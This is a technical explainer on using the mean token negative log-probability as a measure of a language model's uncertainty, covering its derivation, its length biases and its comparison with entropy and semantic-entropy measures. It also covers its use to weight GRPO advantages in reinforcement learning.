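# Token negative log-probability as a measure of a language model's uncertainty, and its use to weight policy-gradient advantages

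## Token probabilities, policy gradients and group-relative advantages

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token it writes. The mean token negative log-probability, or mean token NLL, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over a whole response. It is higher when the model gave lower probability to the tokens it wrote, which means it could more easily have written something else. Because the model already computes these probabilities to generate text, the mean token NLL provides an estimate of its uncertainty about the response with almost no extra computation.

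Since 2025, researchers have used this estimate in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes many responses, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Several methods compare the uncertainty of different responses to the same prompt and use the comparison to set how strongly each response changes the model. They all modify the same standard procedure, which starts from the token probabilities.

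### From logits to the probability of a response

At each position, the network reads the prompt and everything written so far, and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials (*Course Prereqs*, in Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book). With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network then computes new logits for the next position. This repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end.

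Each draw depends on all the draws before it, so the probability of the whole response follows from the chain rule of probability:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token out of $T$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The tokens need not be independent for the formula to hold, because each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens.

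A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly with length, and for 500 tokens at 0.9 each it is about $10^{-23}$, although the model gave every token a high probability. Software therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens and flipping the sign gives the mean token NLL.

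### The policy gradient and its baseline

Reinforcement learning needs a reward $r(x,y)$ for each response. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that checks the answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual verifiers, which return 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, or, for code, run a set of unit tests. A verifier of mathematical answers checks only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning and the right answer also scores 1. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that are easy by the standards of the field. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions that the base model had answered,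 and for 23 of 25 after reinforcement learning, so few of these questions were answered correctly only by luck.

Training aims to maximise the expected reward, which for one prompt is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. The rewards do not depend on the parameters; only the probabilities do. The gradient is therefore $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, a sum over every possible response, which no computer can evaluate. The way out is the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting it turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself samples:

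$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. To apply it, a training algorithm samples a response, scores it, computes the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, and takes a step in that direction proportional to the reward. Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, its gradient is the sum of the token gradients. In the simplest form, a single number multiplies every token's gradient.

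The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong response contributes nothing, while a correct one pushes its own probability up just as hard on a trivial prompt as on a difficult one. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward helps. It leaves the expected gradient alone, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi\,\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

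The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the term containing $b$ contributes nothing to the expected gradient if $b$ is the same for every response. This cancellation does not apply to a quantity that varies between responses, such as a response's own NLL, and a weight built from it generally changes the expected gradient as well as its variance.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, cite the classical result that, under suitable conditions, the variance is lowest when the baseline is the expected reward for the prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, so it is positive if the response did better than the policy does on average on that prompt and negative if it did worse.

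*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) derives how one such update changes the logits at a single position, treating them as freely adjustable. If the sampled token had probability $p$, a step of size $\eta$ with advantage $A$ raises its logit by $\eta A(1-p)$ and lowers every other token's logit by $\eta A$ times that token's own probability. The same advantage therefore changes the sampled token's logit more when that token is less probable. In the three-token example, the increase is $0.33\,\eta A$ if the most likely token is sampled and $0.91\,\eta A$ if the least likely one is.

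### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for this kind of training, learns its baseline with a second network about the same size as the policy, which takes a lot of memory. This approach also suits language models poorly, because the reward normally arrives only at the last token and the second network has to predict it from every earlier one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and computes the baseline from the responses themselves. In 2026, Gong and colleagues called GRPO a cornerstone of training models to reason, with a fast-growing family of variants.

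For each prompt, the current policy samples a group of $G$ responses (*DeepSeekMath* used 64), and a scorer gives each one a reward. GRPO then standardises the rewards within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the verifier gives a group of four responses rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution gets the same −1 as the mistake that made it fail.

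*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out that with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on $q$, the fraction of correct responses in the group. A correct response gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. If only one of the four had been correct, it would have received +1.73 and the three failures −0.58 each. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt in that round.

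Some of the details matter for anyone comparing results:

- The standard deviation of 0.5 comes from dividing the squared deviations by $G$. Dividing by $G-1$ instead gives 0.58, and the advantages become ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, and adds a small constant to guard against division by zero.
- A response's own reward enters the group mean, so the baseline is not quite independent of the response. Gong and colleagues show that, before any division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its true value, three quarters for a group of four. The direction stays the same.
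- Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the updates from prompts on which nearly all responses agree. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division, and notes the price. A lone success among 64 responses gets an advantage of +7.9 with the division and +0.98 without it, and such a success on a hard problem may be exactly what the model needs to learn from.

The last ingredient is the clip. A trainer often takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. GRPO therefore tracks, for every token, the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the updated policy and its probability when the sampler drew it, and maximises the average over tokens of

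$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

As Lambert explains, the gradient vanishes for a token with a positive advantage once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and for a token with a negative advantage once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Everywhere else the update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, a positive-advantage token with an initial probability of 0.5 gets no further push after it reaches 0.6, while one that started at 0.01 gets none after 0.012. The clip therefore allows a much smaller absolute change in probability for improbable tokens. On the first step after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch. The original objective also penalizes drift from a fixed reference model, but many later set-ups for reasoning tasks leave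 this penalty out.

### What the advantage leaves out

In the group of four, the first and fourth responses both receive +1. If the model gave the tokens of the first response a typical probability of 0.95 and those of the fourth 0.6, GRPO would still give both successes the same advantage, although the model was far less certain of the tokens in the fourth. Similarly, both failures get −1, even if one consists of high-probability tokens and the other of improbable ones. The trainer already stores the original token probabilities to compute $\rho$, so it has the information needed to distinguish these cases.

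*DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a learned reward model that gave graded scores, so two correct responses could receive different advantages. The paper attributes GRPO's lead over a simpler method to this gradation. The simpler method reinforces all correct responses equally and ignores wrong ones. Switching to a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 removes the gradation among correct responses and among wrong ones. Weighting advantages by uncertainty reintroduces gradation, using the model's own probabilities.

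Even when advantages are equal, however, plain GRPO updates improbable tokens more than probable ones, according to the logit rule of Zhang and colleagues. A weight that favours uncertain successes increases this difference, while one that favours confident successes works against it.

### Entropy and its collapse

Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is at one position:

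$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. For the distribution 0.67, 0.24, 0.09, the entropy is about 0.83. The negative log-probability (NLL) of the sampled token is 0.41, 1.41 or 2.41, depending on which token is drawn. Entropy is the average of these three values weighted by their probabilities, so it describes the whole distribution rather than the sampled token. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) estimates the entropy of the policy as a whole by averaging token entropy over many sampled responses.

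During reinforcement learning this average tends to fall quickly, which researchers call entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. Collapse is a feedback loop. The sampler draws probable tokens most often, reinforcing them concentrates the distribution further, and the next batch contains even fewer alternatives. Zhang and colleagues show that raising entropy typically requires reinforcing less probable tokens, which are sampled less often, so collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse. Collapse also harms GRPO, because the responses in a group become alike and their advantages no longer distinguish them.

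Researchers disagree about how much harm entropy collapse does. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* fits the relation $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$ between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ across runs that do nothing to control entropy. Under this relation, performance rises as entropy falls and reaches a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a stronger entropy term in the training loss held off the collapse and improved test results. But performance can also improve without a loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept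 rising and ended above that of the run without the bonus. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for a coding test to +0.63 for an instruction-following test, so entropy alone is a poor measure of a model's quality.

### Pass@k, calibration and AUROC

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves with at least one of $k$ sampled responses. Pass@1 is average accuracy, while Pass@k at large $k$ shows how many problems the model can solve at all. If two of four sampled responses are correct, five of the six possible pairs contain a correct one, so the estimate of Pass@2 for that problem is 5/6. Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@k at larger $k$. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in the open models they tested in 2025. The trained versions led at $k=1$, but the base versions caught up as $k$ grew, and on one mathematics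 benchmark a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at $k=128$.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and correctness, and the word has two senses. In the frequency sense, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. In the ranking sense, which Jin and colleagues use, correct responses should receive higher probability than incorrect ones. A model can satisfy either without the other. If it assigns 0.7 to every answer and gets 70% of them right, its confidence matches its accuracy but can't be used to pick out the errors. A model that assigns 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but it is badly calibrated in the frequency sense because none of the answers given 0.98 are correct. Mean token NLL is computed from the probabilities of words and can't be read directly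 as the chance that an answer is correct, so ranking is the more natural test for it.

The usual score for ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. If the two correct responses in the group of four have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.4, then three of the four correct-incorrect pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Rescaling the confidences does not change the AUROC as long as their order stays the same.

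## Computing the mean token negative log-probability

For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the mean token NLL is

$$\bar u(x,y)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

with natural logarithms. Without the division by $T$, the formula gives the summed NLL, which equals $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The exponential of the mean is the perplexity.

Take a response of four tokens:

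| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| NLL | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The summed NLL is 1.07, the mean is 0.27 and the perplexity is 1.31. The third token, to which the model gave a probability of about 0.5, accounts for about 65% of the sum. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the mean would be 0 and the perplexity 1. Neither number has an upper limit. A model that chooses evenly among $k$ tokens at every position has a perplexity of $k$, so people often read perplexity as an effective number of options per token.

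Perplexity rises whenever the mean NLL rises, so both put responses in the same order and have the same AUROC. The gaps between responses differ, however, which matters to any method that uses their size as well as the order. Mean NLLs of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are evenly spaced, but the corresponding perplexities are 1.65, 2.72 and 4.48. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "perplexity" for the length-normalised NLL itself, without the exponential, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing values from different papers.

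### Origins in speech recognition and translation

Huang and colleagues credit perplexity to Frederick Jelinek and co-workers, who proposed it in 1977 as a measure of the difficulty of speech-recognition tasks. Its use to flag doubtful individual outputs draws heavily on machine translation, where researchers in the early 2000s were already using the probability of a whole translation as a confidence score for statistical systems. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied the length-normalised version, the mean token log-probability, to neural systems. They wanted to estimate translation quality without a human reference or a separate model trained on thousands of rated examples, and this was the simplest indicator they tried. Professional translators rated translations of Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs from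 0 to 100, and the indicator's correlation with these ratings ranged from 0.21 for English–German to 0.65 for Romanian–English.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, gave such measures a common basis in information theory and tested them on translation and speech recognition. Because distributions over longer sequences can have higher entropy, they divided every measure by sequence length to obtain a rate, the uncertainty per token. Their estimates came from ensembles of up to ten separately trained models. Such ensembles are rarely practical with large language models, so Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used a single-model version as one of the baselines for their method.

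### Sampled tokens and the whole distribution

Token entropy is the NLL averaged over all the tokens the sampler could have drawn at a position, while the NLL is computed for only the token it drew. Malinin and Gales relate entropy to the chance of an error at that position, and the NLL to the chance that the drawn token is the error.

The same averaging works for whole responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

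The expected summed NLL is the entropy of the response distribution, so the summed NLL of one sampled response is a noisy estimate of how varied the model's responses to a prompt are. Averaging over a group of responses reduces the noise.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove two related results about the mean. First, for texts of a fixed length $N$, the expected mean NLL equals the expected average of the token entropies, and both equal the entropy of the text distribution divided by $N$. Second, as a sampled text grows longer, its own mean NLL converges to the average token entropy along that same text. The reason is that, given everything written so far, the next token's NLL is on average equal to the entropy at that position. The deviations above and below cancel out over a long text, even though each token depends on all the earlier ones.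 (The proof assumes that non-zero token probabilities stay above some tiny lower bound.)

The earlier three-token distribution, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and an entropy of 0.83, shows how quickly mean NLL approaches mean entropy. The NLL at one position has a standard deviation of 0.65. The standard deviation of the mean NLL falls to about 0.07 over 100 such positions and about 0.02 over 1,000. Mean token NLL and mean token entropy are therefore nearly the same measurement for a reasoning response of several thousand tokens.

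The first result requires responses to have a fixed length. Suppose a model stops after a single token with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes ten tokens, the last nine with certainty. The expected summed NLL still equals the entropy of the response distribution, 0.33. But the expected mean NLL is 0.24, while the expected average token entropy is only 0.06, because the rare short response has a high NLL and no low-NLL tokens to average it with. Responses in a GRPO group usually differ in length, so this gap can arise there too, though it matters mainly when some responses are very short.

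### How easy tokens dilute the average

Appending 96 tokens of probability 0.99 to the four-token response raises the summed NLL from 1.07 to 2.04 but lowers the mean from 0.27 to 0.020. The third token's probability is unchanged, yet its contribution to the mean drops from 0.17 to 0.007. A small change in the added tokens now affects the mean more than the one uncertain token does. Lowering their probability from 0.99 to 0.98 would raise the mean from 0.020 to 0.030, while raising the third token's probability to 0.99 instead would lower the mean only to 0.014.

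This is a problem for mathematics, where a single wrong digit can spoil a long solution of mostly predictable notation and grammar. Fomicheva and colleagues found the same problem in much shorter texts. Professional raters gave one translation from Estonian a score of 62, meaning it was understandable and conveyed the overall meaning, and gave another a score of 1. The mean NLLs were 0.50 and 0.48 respectively, so the model appeared slightly more confident in the worse translation. That translation's function words had very high probabilities and its content words had low ones, and these cancelled out in the average.

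Averaging hides differences between token probabilities, but taking logarithms first preserves some of this information. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average probability as two tokens at 0.5, but their mean NLL is 1.20 rather than 0.69, because the negative logarithm rises steeply as probability approaches zero. Some different patterns still give the same mean NLL, such as probabilities of 0.25 and 1 compared with 0.5 and 0.5. Fomicheva and colleagues therefore also tried the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities, which separates these two cases.

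Some evidence suggests that such patterns carry information about errors. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared the token entropies of hallucinated and faithful answers for ten models on eight question-answering datasets. After they removed the difference in means, the shapes of the two distributions still differed significantly in all 80 combinations of model and dataset. However, they pooled all the tokens from 500 responses in each experiment, and with that many observations even a small difference reaches significance. The practical gain was modest for their score, which combines the mean entropy with the highest entropy in the response, after converting each to its rank among reference values. With Llama 3 8B on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the score's AUROC was 0.627, against 0.606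 for perplexity. With GPT-4o mini on GSM8K, it did slightly worse than perplexity, at 0.669 against 0.682.

### What the sum and the mean assume about length

A 500-token response and a 1,000-token response can both have a mean NLL of 0.3, but their sums would be 150 and 300. When lengths vary this much, ranking responses by the sum is close to ranking them by length. The sum measures how likely the model was to write that exact text. It is less suited to measuring uncertainty about the content, because each additional token increases it, including tokens that only spell out a step the model had little uncertainty about.

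According to Kuhn and colleagues, dividing by length assumes that the expected uncertainty of a response does not depend on its length. They accept that this is sometimes approximately true and that normalising has worked in practice, but say it has little theoretical justification so far. Their counterexample is TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short reference answers. A model that has to match a short answer may well be more uncertain when it writes a long one, and normalising then removes a useful signal. The convergence result of Mudireddy and colleagues lets the mean be interpreted as the average entropy per token, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty per token is the right thing to compare between a short response and a long one.

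Malinin and Gales found that normalising by length nearly always helped in their experiments. They scored each uncertainty measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which reflects how quickly average quality improves as outputs are replaced with correct ones, most uncertain first. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Dividing the summed NLL by length raised it from 0.31 to 0.47 for English–German translation, and from 0.27 to 0.67 for transcripts of recorded meetings.

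The exception is a case of dilution. When the researchers gave French sentences to the English–German translation system, it tended to copy the French words into its output with high confidence. In distinguishing these inputs from ordinary English ones, the summed score had an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance. The normalised score had an AUROC of 0.22, so by that measure the system was usually more confident on the French inputs than on the English ones. Malinin and Gales suggest that a long output is likely to contain a few tokens that the system failed to copy, and that averaging masks the high uncertainty at those tokens.

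These results may not carry over to reasoning. The length of a translation or transcript depends mostly on the input, so the sum penalises long inputs for no good reason. When a model solves a problem, the input does less to determine the length of the output, which can reflect how difficult the problem is for the model. Training experiments with SCARL, a method that weights advantages by uncertainty, compared the sum with the mean.

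### The length bias that remains after normalising

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how much each version depends on length. They took random samples of 2,000 examples from translation, summarisation and mathematics datasets, had language models of 8 or 9 billion parameters answer them, and fitted a straight line to uncertainty as a function of response length. With Llama 3.1 8B, and with both quantities on normalised scales, the slopes were:

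| Measure | GSM8K (mathematics) | XSum (summarisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Summed NLL | +0.418 | +0.142 |
| Mean token NLL | −0.109 | −0.261 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.098 | −0.283 |

The sum rises with length, as expected, but the mean falls, so longer responses look more confident. On XSum this bias is larger than the sum's. Dilution would produce this pattern if longer responses contain a larger share of predictable tokens. On GSM8K, accuracy fell with length (slope −0.277), probably because harder problems need longer solutions. The mean NLL therefore makes longer responses look more confident even though they are more often wrong.

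To correct for length, they fit a line $\hat u=\alpha T+\beta$ to the uncertainties of a training sample, where $T$ is the response length, and subtract the line's prediction from each new score. This leaves the part of the score that length does not explain. Suppose the line predicts a mean NLL of 0.30 at 200 tokens and 0.20 at 600. A 200-token response with a mean of 0.28 then gets a corrected score of −0.02, and a 600-token response with a mean of 0.25 gets +0.05. The longer response has the lower mean NLL, but after the correction it is rated the less confident of the two.

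For translation this is enough, because quality there hardly depends on length. For mathematics and summarisation it would throw away a real relationship, so the authors fit a second line, $\hat q=\delta T+\gamma$, to the quality of the responses and use

$$u_{\text{corrected}}=u-\hat u-\hat q.$$

If quality falls with length, subtracting $\hat q$ raises the uncertainty assigned to longer responses again, this time by an amount that matches their actual error rate. The second line requires labelled examples.

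On GSM8K, the correction raised the prediction rejection ratio of the mean NLL from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B. On XSum, the average gain was only 0.01. The summed NLL gained almost nothing on GSM8K, presumably because it already rises with length, as errors do. Before correction, it did slightly better there than the mean, at 0.32 for Llama and 0.30 for Gemma. This weakens the usual argument for using the mean in mathematics, although the corrected mean did better than the sum.

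Vashurin and colleagues compared responses to different problems, where length partly reflects difficulty. A GRPO group contains responses to a single problem, and the model may have written a long one because it digressed or because it checked its work. The slope within groups could therefore be quite different from the slope across problems. It could also change as training alters how much the model writes, so a trainer would have to keep refitting the line. The verifier would at least supply the labels for the second line.

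### Temperature, truncation and the choice of tokens

A sampler often modifies the model's distribution before drawing from it. It may divide the logits by a temperature, which sharpens the distribution if the temperature is below 1 and flattens it if the temperature is above 1. It may also truncate the distribution by discarding the least likely tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The NLL can therefore be computed from either the original or the modified probabilities.

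With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the most likely token has a probability of 0.67 and an NLL of 0.41. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability rises to 0.87 and its NLL falls to 0.14. If truncation leaves only one token at each step, that token gets a probability of 1, so every response has an NLL of zero however uncertain the model was. Computing the NLL from the unmodified distribution avoids these changes in probability, but the sampling settings still affect which tokens are scored. If the sampler draws at a temperature of 0.5 and the trainer scores with the original probabilities, the expected NLL is 0.56 instead of 0.83, because the sampler picks the likely token more often. The expected NLL matches the entropy only when the sampler draws from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities. NLLs are comparable within a group, whose responses normally share the same settings, but not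 between runs with different settings. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature and sampling method can considerably affect how well uncertainty measures perform.

The mean should cover only tokens the model generated, which excludes the prompt and any text inserted by a tool such as a search engine. It is harder to decide whether to include the reasoning or only the final answer. Suppose a response has 2,000 reasoning tokens with a mean NLL of 0.30, followed by ten answer tokens with a mean of 1.0. The mean over the whole response is 0.303, so uncertainty about the answer has almost no effect on it. Averaging over the answer alone would reveal that uncertainty. But the answer's probabilities are conditioned on the reasoning, and a model that has just derived "42" will usually give "42" a high probability whether or not the derivation is sound. An answer-only score therefore largely measures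 how firmly the answer follows from the text before it.

The reasoning tokens add uncertainty about wording. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The summed NLL of "It's Paris" is 0.92, but the meaning "Paris" has a total probability of 0.9, which corresponds to an NLL of only 0.11, so most of the measured uncertainty is about phrasing. Thousands of reasoning tokens involve many such choices, and the mean NLL counts them the same way as uncertainty about the mathematics.

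The trainer can compute the NLL with either the policy that sampled the response or the current, partly updated policy. The two give the same value at the first gradient step on a batch. After that, responses with positive advantages have generally become more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, so an NLL recomputed with the current policy partly measures the effect of the update. It also depends on the parameters being trained, so gradients would flow through it unless the trainer blocks them. The sampling policy's log-probabilities avoid both problems because they are fixed, and they measure how uncertain the model was when it generated the response.

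### Why the measure costs almost nothing in GRPO

A GRPO trainer already stores the sampling policy's log-probabilities to compute the ratio $\rho$, so it only has to average them over each response and flip the sign. For a group of 64 responses of 1,000 tokens each, this reduces 64,000 stored numbers to 64 averages, which takes far less compute than generating the text. A trainer that makes only one update per batch could omit the ratio, but it still has to compute the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens to obtain the gradient.

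Other measures of uncertainty require more information or computation. Token entropy needs the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at every position, often more than 100,000, whereas the NLL needs only one. Fomicheva and colleagues obtained better estimates for translation by running the network 30 times with random parts of it switched off, and Malinin and Gales had to train several models. The semantic entropy of Kuhn and colleagues groups sampled answers by meaning before computing an entropy, so different wordings of the same answer don't raise it. GRPO already provides the samples, but a second model then has to compare them in pairs, up to 2,016 pairs for a group of 64. The result is also a single number for the prompt, so it can't distinguish one response in the group from another.

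## How well token probabilities predict wrong answers

The mean token NLL predicts errors better than chance, but usually not by much. Villani and colleagues tested perplexity, which ranks responses exactly as the mean NLL does, on all 80 of their model-dataset pairs. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1. Another model judged which answers were wrong, and in the median test 27% were. The median AUROC was 0.652, which means that in a typical test, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower mean NLL than a randomly chosen right one about 35% of the time.

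Results varied widely around that median. Perplexity scored 0.781 for Llama 3 8B on SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems, but 0.501, which is chance level, for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K. Stronger models did not always have more informative probabilities. On TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.748 for the same 1B model and only 0.622 for GPT-4o mini.

### Rival measures on the same answers

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with other measures. The models worked as agents, alternating between reasoning and tool calls for up to six steps before giving a final answer. They answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, and yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which need unstated intermediate steps. In each setting, the paper compared all measures on the same 1,024 answers, so differences in AUROC can't come from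 differences in the answers.

| Measure | HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token NLL | 0.704 | 0.791 | 0.653 |
| Summed NLL | 0.689 | 0.796 | 0.666 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.660 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.753 | 0.830 | 0.692 |
| Trained reader of hidden states | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.719 |

The two NLL scores and token entropy stay within 0.025 of one another in every setting, so choosing among them matters less than the choice of model or task. Villani and colleagues report even closer agreement, with perplexity and mean token entropy having the same AUROC to three decimal places on all eight datasets for five of their models. Two different quantities computed on short answers would not be expected to agree this closely, and their code may have derived both from the token entropies. If so, the conclusion would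 hardly change, because the two measures differ so little in the agent tests.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, as noted earlier, groups sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group $c$ if a second model judges that each implies the other, and the group's probability $p(c)$ is the total probability of its members. The score is then

$$-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c).$$

In the earlier example of "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but only 0.33 over the two meanings.

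In the tests of Shi and colleagues, semantic entropy beat the mean NLL by 0.04 to 0.05 but needed ten sampled trajectories. Other studies found the opposite. With GPT-4o mini, Villani and colleagues measured a higher AUROC for perplexity than for semantic entropy on all eight datasets, with perplexity averaging 0.674 and semantic entropy 0.578. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested three text models and three vision-language models on three datasets each. Token entropy, computed from one answer, averaged 0.640. Semantic entropy, computed from twenty samples, averaged 0.610 and fell to 0.488 on one set of factual questions.

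Hoche and colleagues attribute this weakness to the model that compares the answers. They gave a standard comparison model 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity score was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method using such scores will often split one meaning into several groups and overestimate uncertainty. To test this explanation, they trained a small encoder on right and wrong answers to a separate set of questions to recognize when two answers state the same fact. Using this encoder, with no other change, raised the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.726.

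Much of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from how well they group answers. Final answers in the agent tests were short phrases or yes/no, which are easy to group. Each of the ten samples was also a complete trajectory, so the agent could find different evidence each time.

How well uncertainty scores predict wrong answers also depends on the model being tested. On questions about news articles, *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.761 for semantic entropy with Qwen3.5-4B, but only 0.612 with Gemma4-4B. An entropy score computed from a single Gemma answer had a lower AUROC, 0.462, but required about 21 generated tokens per question, compared with 210 for semantic entropy.

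### The summed NLL of the most likely answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that a model's uncertainty can be measured from one response, the most likely one. They start from scoring rules, which are functions that grade a probability distribution against what happens. The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of $-\log p$ for the outcome that occurs, and its expected value is the entropy, which can only be estimated by sampling. The zero-one rule gives a penalty of 1 unless the outcome is the one the distribution rated most likely. Its expected value is $1-\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely response. Ranking questions by this quantity gives the same order as ranking them by the summed NLL of $y^*$.

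No one can search all possible responses for $y^*$, so they approximate it by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step:

$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\max_{v}\,\pi_\theta(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

They also show why the maximum is easier to estimate than the entropy. If responses nearly as probable as $y^*$ have a combined probability of 30%, there is a 97% chance that ten samples include at least one of them. The number of samples that guarantees an accurate entropy estimate grows with the square of the range of the log-probabilities, and that range can be very large for whole responses.

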